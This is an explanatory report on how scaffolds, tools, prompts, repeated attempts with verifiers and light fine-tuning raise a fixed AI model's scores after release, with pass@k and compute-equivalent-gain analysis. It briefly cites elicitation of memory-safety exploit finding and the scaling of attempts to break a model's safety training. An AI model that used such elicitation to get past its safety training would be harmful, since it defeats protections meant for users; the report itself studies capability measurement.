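# How scaffolds, tools, prompts and light fine-tuning added after release make an AI model's rare successes reliable

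## What can change after a model is released

A large language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and after release they change only if someone trains the model further. But users usually reach the model through a program that supplies instructions, passes on documents, runs tools and decides when the work is finished. People can keep improving that program long after release, so a model can score higher on the same test months after launch. Techniques that improve a model's performance after its initial training are called post-training enhancements, and they range from a better-worded prompt to a short round of further training.

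Suppose an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps, attempts a hard programming task 20 times on launch day and succeeds once. Half a year later, another team gives it a debugger, a test to run and more time, without changing the model's weights, and it succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts. The model could already produce a correct solution at launch, but it rarely did.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, retested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark (a fixed set of scored test tasks) that Meta had published earlier that year. On tasks that require finding an input that overflows a program's memory buffer, the model had averaged 0.05 out of 1. In Meta's test, it received a whole source file and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built a program, Naptime, that gave the model a code browser, a Python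 interpreter, a debugger, up to 16 steps and an automatic check on the result. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 within ten attempts.

When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt, every point came from half-credit answers that happened to have the right length. The 0.05 therefore did not mean one full success in 20, and Naptime did more here than make a rare success frequent. Not every model and task benefited as much. On a single attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.01 to 0.04. On a second group of tasks, which ask for an input that crashes a program, GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score rose from 0.26 to 0.32 once both set-ups had the same crash detector and the testers had removed an accidental shortcut.

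### The scaffold and its loop

Engineers call the program around a fixed model a scaffold or a harness. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses, the harness controls how tools are presented to the model, what stays in the context (the text the model reads before it writes), how errors are reported to the model, and when the agent retries or stops.

The simplest common scaffold is the ReAct loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues built around a frozen Google model, PaLM-540B, in *ReAct* (2022). In each turn of their Wikipedia version, the scaffold sends the model a few worked examples, the question and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a thought, for instance that it must find out who produced a film before it can look up the producer's birthplace. It then writes an action in a fixed format: "search" with the name of a page, "lookup"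 with a phrase to find on that page, or "finish" with an answer. The scaffold carries out the action. For a search, it fetches the first five sentences of the page, or five similar titles if no such page exists. It adds this text to the context as an observation, and the next turn starts from the longer context. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a newer agent system, points out that this lets the agent correct itself, since an observation that contradicts its expectation can redirect the next thought.

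The loop ends when the model writes "finish" or reaches a limit. Yao and colleagues set the limit at seven steps for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The loop alone answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.4% when the same model reasoned step by step without tools. Taking a majority vote among 21 step-by-step answers raised the score to 33.4%, and using the loop with such a vote as a fallback raised it to 35.1%. In a hand-checked sample of the loop's failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

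Small changes to a harness can affect task success even when the model's weights stay the same. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one coding harness. The control gives the model the full conversation in time order. The other mechanically shortens older tool results as the context fills and intervenes when the work stalls or repeats itself. Task success differed between the two, and the paper concludes that evaluations should treat model and harness as a single solver. A related technique, context compaction, replaces earlier parts of a run with a summary so that the agent can continue past its context window, the most text the model can read at once.

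But the size of the effect varies a great deal. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of software repairs, two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored almost the same under three scaffolds. Only one of six pairwise comparisons showed a significant difference, of 1.7 percentage points. Kimi K3 did, however, use 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

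### Five kinds of enhancement

The most widely used classification has five categories. It comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review of published techniques. The last column below applies only to the example given, since other techniques in the same category may differ.

| Kind | What changes | Example | Weights of the answering model |
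|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can use outside programs | WebGPT: GPT-3 learns to use a web browser from about 6,200 human demonstrations | Change |
| Prompting | The text that the model receives | Chain of thought: the prompt contains worked solutions, and the model writes out its own steps before it answers | Stay the same |
| Scaffolding | The program that organises the work | AutoGPT: GPT-4 splits a goal into sub-tasks, ranks them, stores them and works through them | Stay the same |
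| Solution choice | The way one answer emerges from many candidates | The model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem, and a separately trained grader picks the one to submit | Stay the same |
| Data | The material for further training | A model writes coding puzzles and solutions, a computer checks them, and the model trains on the correct ones | Change |

Enhancements that change a model's weights involve fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and fine-tuning on that scale counts as light. They also express each technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement in score.

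The categories overlap, as the review notes. Naptime combines tools, a scaffold and repeated attempts with an automatic check. It needed no fine-tuning because Glazunov and Brand chose models that could already call tools, whereas GPT-3 had to be taught to browse for WebGPT. Prompting also mattered in Naptime. Adding one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the buffer-overflow score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when it was allowed 20 attempts.

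### Reliability and reach

Two measures describe how often an agent succeeds. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Testers usually make more than k attempts at each task and estimate the measure from the full record, with a formula that Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use in their study of automatically improved harnesses:

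pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. For the imagined agent with one success in 20, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 50% and pass@20 is 100%. After the upgrade to 15 successes in 20, pass@1 rises to 75% and pass@20 stays at 100%.

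Pass@1 measures reliability because every attempt counts, so it keeps rising as an agent solves the same task more often. Pass@k counts only the first success on each task, so at large k it measures reach, rising only when the agent solves tasks it had not solved before. A rise in pass@1 alone does not show whether reliability or reach has improved, because solving new tasks also raises it. A pass@1 of 50% may mean that an agent always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time.

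Current agents can solve many more tasks than they solve reliably. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports four runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on each of 100 hard command-line tasks, with an unmodified scaffold. The model passed 56.75% of all runs. It solved 71 tasks at least once but only 37 every time, so 34 tasks had both successes and failures under identical conditions. A better scaffold can raise the score on those 34 without expanding what the agent can do.

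Reliability and reach can even rank systems in opposite orders. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 69 tasks in which an agent has to keep building on its own code, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 10.1%. Counted by tasks solved at least once in four runs, Argon led with 27.5% against 24.6%. (Each figure belongs to a model together with its harness.)

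The tasks a model is found able to solve depend on the number of attempts and on the scaffold. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which records tests of small coding agents, warns against reading "never solved" as "cannot solve", because a task that an agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of staying unsolved through eight runs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research, and finds that Claude Opus 4.5 solves each task with at least one of the scaffolds tried, as does GPT-5.4. Someone would have to know in advance which scaffold suits which task to get all those successes.

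A model's occasional right answers are of little use to someone who cannot tell them from its wrong ones. Telling them apart requires a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is correct. Naptime's verifier is close to ideal because a program either crashes or does not. Written proofs have no such test. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the language model itself as the verifier. They gave it a separate prompt to check a proof step by step and list the errors, then had it revise the proof to address them. The pipeline accepted a proof only if it passed five checks. They did not measure how often this verifier errs, but their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a serious error and sometimes flags gaps that a mathematician would accept.

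Their work also shows why length limits matter. A token budget is the total text an agent may read and write before a run stops. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar but narrower limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft of a proof. The pipeline got round this limit by splitting the work into several queries, each with a fresh allowance.

Elicitation generally means getting a model to show what it can do. A launch-time score reflects the scaffold, tools and budget that testers had at or before release. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what the same model reaches with better elicitation. Kim and colleagues use "elicitation" more narrowly, for more frequent success on tasks already within reach, and call solving further tasks "expansion". One of their HotpotQA questions, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*,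 illustrates expansion. The original harness used the question itself as its second search query and failed to find the producer's page in all 128 runs. The improved harness searched for the name found in the first search. It reached the page in 125 of 128 runs, and the model, with its weights unchanged, answered correctly in 122.

### Three sources of a higher score

When a score rises months after a release, the gain may come from outsiders working with fixed weights, from further fine-tuning by the developer, or from a new model. This report covers the first two and discusses new models only for comparison.

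Huang and Yang, who work outside the model's developer, improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with a pipeline. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had the model write 32 solutions to each problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and choose the best, which earned 31.6%. With the pipeline, the same model solved five of the six problems. However, Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure to get correct solutions, so the two results had different compute budgets. A university competition later that year provides better evidence. MathArena tested the pipeline there, and it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

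InstructGPT is the classic example of a developer fine-tuning an existing model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on examples of people following instructions, and then against a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.31% of the original training compute. It made the model much better at following instructions but did not improve its results on many standard language benchmarks. A model can also be fine-tuned on an agent's own successes. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer and trained smaller versions of Google's PaLM on them. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters, or weights, beat every prompting method they had tried on the 62-billion-parameter version. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if its developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning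 as a service.

A new model comes from a separate, expensive training run, so its score doesn't show what the old model's weights can do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* notes that agent leaderboards typically give one accuracy figure per agent, which combines the contributions of the model and the scaffold. If two entries differ in both, the difference in score can't be attributed to either one. Measuring the gain on fixed weights requires a comparison that keeps the exact model version and changes the scaffold.

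## Why an unchanged model can succeed more often

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A scaffold can take advantage of this by making several attempts and keeping the best result. It can also make each attempt more likely to succeed by catching mistakes early, supplying information the model lacked, or dividing a long computation into short calls. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but part of its benefit may also come from making correct answers the model could already produce more common.

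### Repeated attempts with a perfect check

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A perfect verifier accepts every right answer and no wrong one, so the scaffold succeeds whenever at least one attempt does. Its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, 14 attempts give about 51% and 50 attempts give about 92%. (Ten attempts give 40%. The earlier example had a pass@10 of 50% because it drew the ten from a record of 20 attempts that contained exactly one success.)

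Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made this approach well known with *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from several open models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with unit tests, they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an unchanged agent scaffold. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best published single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

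That is a large gain, but much smaller than the formula suggests. With p = 15.9%, the formula gives 58% after only five attempts, but DeepSeek's measured figure was 29.6%. The formula overestimates coverage because it treats every task as equally hard. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 5%, but 50 attempts per task bring coverage to just under 50%, not the 92% the formula gives. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula with the average success rate gives an upper limit, which coverage reaches only if all tasks have the same rate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, so the formula gives 96% coverage after ten attempts. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost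 never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Differences between tasks also affect how quickly failures decline with more attempts. On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. But across a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues often found that failures followed a power law, which is a much slower decline. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true. If a benchmark's tasks have success rates spaced evenly from 0 to 100%, the expected share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had a rate of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts. Tasks with tiny success rates account for almost all of the remaining failures, and there are enough of them to slow the decline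 across the benchmark.

In general form, the power law is

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this law holds for large k exactly when the density of tasks near a success rate of zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). They checked the explanation on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia family of open models: each problem improved exponentially, while the average followed the power law. It also accounts for an exception. In tests of prompts meant to break a model's safety training, Llama 3 8B improved faster than any power law, because every prompt worked within the attempts allowed and so there was no group of very hard cases.

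Testers can therefore forecast coverage from the spread of success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the number of successes on each task, including tasks with no successes, then use that distribution to estimate the exponent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this approach to predict coverage over many more attempts than testers have made.

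### When the check makes mistakes

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and its verifier passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier will pass all 50 right answers and about 47 of the 950 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 51% of the time. Making more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't improve the odds that the accepted answer is right.

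Iyengar gives the exact formula for a scaffold that picks at random among the accepted answers:

chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. The ceiling is a/s. In the example, a is 5% and s is 9.75%. A scaffold that stops at the first accepted answer has the same chance of success.

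| Case, each with an average success rate of 5% | 1 attempt | 14 attempts | 50 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard tasks, perfect verifier | 5% | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Equally hard tasks, verifier passes 5% of wrong answers | 5% | 39% | 51% | 51% |
| Half the tasks at 10% and half at 0%, perfect verifier | 5% | 39% | 50% | 50% |

The ceiling depends heavily on both rates. If the verifier passed only 1% of wrong answers, the ceiling would rise to 84%. If it still passed 5% but the model were right only 1% of the time, the ceiling would fall to 17%. A model that succeeds less often therefore needs a stricter verifier to reach the same ceiling.

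Rejecting right answers does less damage when there are many attempts. With a verifier that rejected half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, the success rate could still approach 100%, but the scaffold would need 28 attempts instead of 14 to reach 51%. With only one attempt, rejecting a right answer means failing the task, because no later attempt can make up for it. Iyengar reports a test on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software bugs, in which a language model judged a coding agent's patches. The agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs when its single patch was submitted without the judge, and 25.1% when the patch was submitted only if the judge approved it.

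*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how far retries can raise accuracy on simple programming tasks. The study used the original unit tests of two benchmarks to accept or reject programs, and much larger test suites to determine which programs were correct. Even with unlimited retries, several weaker models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. When each wrong program that passed the original tests carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models, it could be zero if the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program.

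As models get stronger, one measure of verifier error can fall while another rises. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the accepted programs was wrong when the model was weak. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, and found that it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o writes fewer wrong programs, but its wrong programs pass more often. The share of wrong programs accepted, if measured with an old model, may therefore be too low for a new one.

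Tests can also give different results for the same program. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, so some repeated attempts may have passed by luck. Their results were similar when they removed those problems.

An imperfect verifier can still be worth using. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Scout, to recognise wrong steps in agent runs, then used it to choose among several complete runs by the same agent. The unchanged agent's success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

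### Voting when no verifier exists

Without a verifier, a scaffold can submit the most common answer among the attempts. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts are wrong. A right answer that appears in 30% of attempts will usually be the most common if the wrong attempts are spread over dozens of different answers.

Voting fails when the right answer is rare and the model keeps repeating the same mistake. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give one particular wrong answer, 100 attempts produce about five votes for the right answer and 30 for that wrong one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the right answer wins goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

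Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark. When they increased the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting answers by voting, with a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) and with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. None of these methods selected a correct answer for most of the problems that had one.

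On hard questions, voting can do worse than a single attempt. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and majority voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. The problem also affects models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and found that reasoning made two independent wrong answers more likely to match. The overall harm was modest, however, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome.

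### Catching errors during a run

Long tasks fail often even when each step usually succeeds. If a task has 20 steps and each one succeeds 86% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.86^20, or about 5%. Now suppose that the scaffold notices a share c of the failed steps and lets the agent repeat each of them once, with the same 86% chance. The run then succeeds with probability

(0.86 + 0.14 · c · 0.86)^20

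If the scaffold detects half of the failed steps, the agent completes the whole task about 19% of the time. If it detects 90% of them, the success rate rises to about 53%, and the agent repeats only about one step in eight, for a total of about 23 steps. Repeating the whole run 14 times and using a perfect verifier to pick out a success would give about the same success rate, but could take 280 steps.

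The calculation assumes that the agent can undo a failed step. That is easy in a text editor, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a database may be unable to undo it. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that revising a decision in the model's context does not reverse what the agent has already changed in its environment. Some scaffolds therefore save both the context and the environment's state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records matching checkpoints of the agent's context and a controlled environment, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and harnesses, but it only works for changes inside the environment that the scaffold controls.

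Agents recover from their own mistakes less often than in the example with 90% detection. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs by many different agents, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. After that mistake, the agent solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the error. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps in tasks that take several rounds of tool use. If the agent in the 20-step example repaired its failed steps at that rate, it would succeed about 9% of the time.

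Real mistakes also cluster rather than occur independently. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. More runs therefore stay free of errors than the simple formula gives for the same average error rate, but a retry that builds on earlier mistakes may succeed less than 86% of the time.

The feedback an agent gets after a mistake seems to matter a great deal. Coding agents in the same study often failed to notice their errors but recovered anyway, because test results and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck, because their environment gave them less information about what to do next. Recovery depended on the task and its feedback, not on the agent framework. Adding a retry loop may therefore achieve little unless the scaffold also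 adds a test, a log or another signal the agent can act on.

### Reaching information that the old loop missed

Repeated attempts barely help if a task requires a document that the scaffold never retrieves. The chance of success on each attempt, p, is then zero or close to it, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, stays near zero for any realistic number of attempts. For example, on the *Blow Out* question that Kim and colleagues examined, the original harness missed the producer's page in all 128 runs, and a better search query then found it almost every time.

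A run of 128 failures does not by itself prove that success was impossible, since a model with a true success rate of 2.3% would produce such a run about one time in 20. The logs strengthen the case that it was impossible with the old harness, because they show that the harness sent a query that could not find the page. Kim and colleagues argue that harness changes can help more when an agent's actions determine what it sees next. On tasks where the model receives a fixed input and returns an answer, the harness can mostly only rearrange or add to that input.

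Access to new tools or information helps only if the model can use it. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from each of the eight Pythia models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none solved any of them. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. A debugger or a better search tool would probably have made little difference, just as Naptime's tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

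### Shifting probability by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can raise p itself. If training lifts a model's success rate on a task from 5% to 51%, one attempt is about as likely to succeed as the best of 14 attempts by the original model, picked by a perfect verifier, and the user no longer needs the verifier.

A common method is to collect many attempts, keep those that a verifier accepts, and train the model on them, as Yao and colleagues did with 3,000 successful ReAct runs. If the verifier is imperfect, some of the training examples will be wrong. With a success rate of 5% and a verifier that passes 5% of wrong answers, about 51% of the examples are right, and a model that learned to reproduce exactly this mixture would be right equally often. Repeating the process with the same fixed tests would not help, since all the remaining wrong answers already pass them. If the model never solves a task,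 the method yields no correct examples of that task.

Real training is more complicated than this because a model can apply what it learns on one task to others. Kim and colleagues summarise a dispute about reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Some researchers found that it raised pass@1, but that the advantage over the model before this training shrank or reversed when many attempts were allowed. This is consistent with training making answers the model could already produce more likely. Others found that training widened the range of tasks the model could solve, especially when it could use tools. The result also seems to depend on what the model saw in its original training and on how hard the training tasks were.

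### Computations too large for one call

A scaffold can also let a model complete computations that it could not carry out in a single call. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) illustrates this with the problem of determining whether any route leads from a start point to a target in a network of points and one-way links.

In one example, the model only has to answer simple questions of the form "is there a link from point u to point v?" The scaffold combines the answers into a correct search for a path to the target by keeping a list of the points it has reached so far. It asks the model about links leading out of those points, adds each newly reached point to the list, and stops when it reaches the target or runs out of new points. For a network of N points, this takes at most N² questions, so a network of 100 points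 needs no more than 10,000.

A model without the scaffold has to answer the whole question from a description of the network. Current language models are built on transformers, a kind of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, any transformer can be simulated by circuits of a class known as TC⁰, which also have a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve everything in NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every route-finding problem in one pass.

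The main theorem extends this to models that write a short chain of thought, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of tokens. There are few enough possible chains of that length for a circuit to check them all in parallel, so the model stays in TC⁰. The theorem does not cover long chains of thought, which can give a model much more computing power. It also concerns inputs of every possible size, so a particular model might still handle every network it would be given in practice.

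Gai and colleagues then tested whether training could replace a scaffold. They recorded runs of a small model inside a search scaffold and trained a "student" of the same size to reproduce them without the scaffold. The student did worse than the scaffolded model on bracket-matching and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and training it on 20 times as many runs barely helped. Larger students did better. With one search method, the largest ones outperformed the scaffolded model on Sokoban, but with another they only narrowed the gap. Longer reasoning also helped. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that wrote out at least 19 steps matched the scaffolded model without using the scaffold.

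On the arithmetic problems, however, the scaffold also had a verifier that knew the correct next step, so part of its lead came from extra information. In a test on competition mathematics, the scaffold had no verifier. It called Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, up to 85 times, first to write independent solutions and then to combine them in stages. It scored 43.6%, compared with about 31% for the model alone and about 36% for the trained student. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. That fits the theory, but larger models are usually better at mathematics anyway, so the experiment cannot show that the smaller student fell short for lack of computing power.

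The same scaffold did little for QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write proofs. No version of the scaffold produced a clear improvement with up to seven calls. A much larger tree of calls did, but its full record would have been more than five times as long as the context window that Gai and colleagues had considered for training a student model.

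## Estimates of the gains in units of training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics benchmark may represent a very different amount of progress from ten on a general-knowledge quiz, so raw scores cannot show which enhancement helps more. Training compute is a common unit, because models trained with more compute usually score higher on most benchmarks. In a December 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues therefore compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

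### How the calculation works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide to get the gain: CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose an enhancement raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. If a model without the enhancement would need five times the training compute to score 50%, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. A CEG of 1 means no gain. The definition assumes that developers trained all the models compute-optimally, which means they chose the model size and amount of training text that get the best score from a given amount of compute.

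The third step is the hard one because nobody trains a large new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published papers for cases in which a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the CEG.

Toolformer is their first example. Its developers fine-tuned a finished 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks for factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute at about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for GPT-3 and 1.5 × 10²² for Toolformer. The ratio is about 20.7, so they report a CEG of more than 20. The fine-tuning took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP,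 about 0.1% of the original training compute.

The gain was much smaller on other tasks. On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT-66B, which was trained with about seven times as much compute, so the CEG is at least 7. On translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it had a translation tool, so the CEG is about 1.

When researchers have tested the plain model at several sizes, they can fit a curve to its scores and get a point estimate of the gain instead of a bound. One technique in the review trains a verifier on human judgements of every step in a solution, not just on whether the final answer is right. The technique raised a mathematics score by about 8 percentage points. In the same study, a model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying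 training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

### Results and costs

The table gives nine results from the review. Inference cost means the compute used to answer one question, relative to the same model without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use five tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; about 1 on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
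| Chain of thought: a prompt with worked solutions | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | About 80 times |
| Verification: a trained grader picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Step-by-step feedback for the verifier | About 8, on top of ordinary verification | About 0.001% | Unchanged |
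| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science benchmarks; over 67 on the hardest mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Tree of Thoughts: a search through partial solutions | Not enough data | None | About 100 times |
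| Parsel: splitting a program into functions and testing combinations | Not enough data | No estimate | No estimate |

Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues could estimate were equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. In a shorter summary, they put the typical range at 5 to 30 times. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, but the cleaned scientific text was one of a few exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the main result, a gain of about 5 times for less than 1% of the compute, but it relies on the same review and adds no new measurements.

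Paying 200 times the price of a single answer is trivial next to the estimated $50 million of compute that trained GPT-4, a figure cited by Davidson and colleagues, if someone wants to solve one hard problem. A company that serves millions of users would notice the expense. Because so many people can afford these techniques, Davidson and colleagues propose that developers leave a safety buffer when they judge a model's dangerous capabilities. The cost estimates leave out human work. The step-by-step verifier needed about 800,000 labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

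For some enhancements, a CEG may not exist. A language model on its own cannot browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, however much compute went into its training, so no C′ would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent scaffolds with each other in such cases. In tests by Gai and colleagues, larger models matched a scaffolded one, but this doesn't provide a CEG either, because the larger models had learned from the scaffold's runs.

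### How reliable the figures are

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they say they have little confidence in any single figure. They think the estimates are more informative taken together, as evidence that cheap enhancements can match a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. But several of the problems they identify push the figures in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the estimates share.

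Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting twice. Their first estimate, a gain of 9, came from Google's PaLM models. On school mathematics problems, the prompt helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than an increase to 540 billion parameters did. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than a model trained well with the same compute would have, which made the prompt look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks involved less mathematics than the original ones, which also lowers the gain, so the new numbers aren't a direct correction of the old one.

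Chain of thought raised the larger model's score on an eighth benchmark, Aqua, by more than 10 percentage points, but the CEG was 0.05, which would normally mean that the prompt did great harm. The calculation failed because the larger model without the prompt had scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted curve sloped downward. More generally, a very high or strange CEG may only show that extra training compute does little for that benchmark.

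Fitted curves also become unreliable far beyond the data. For a version of PaLM fine-tuned on the cleaned scientific text, a direct comparison of two models gave a gain on MATH, a set of competition problems, equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 67. A fitted line gave a multiple of 1,700, and adding a majority vote raised the estimate to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

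Even a simple comparison of two models depends on the score chosen for the larger one. The figure for LATS is a lower bound of 10. GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much training compute. But Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, list GPT-4 scores from four papers, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which clearly beats three of those scores but only matches the highest. They also estimate that LATS multiplies inference compute by about 168 instead of 80, and the developers of LATS confirmed the higher figure.

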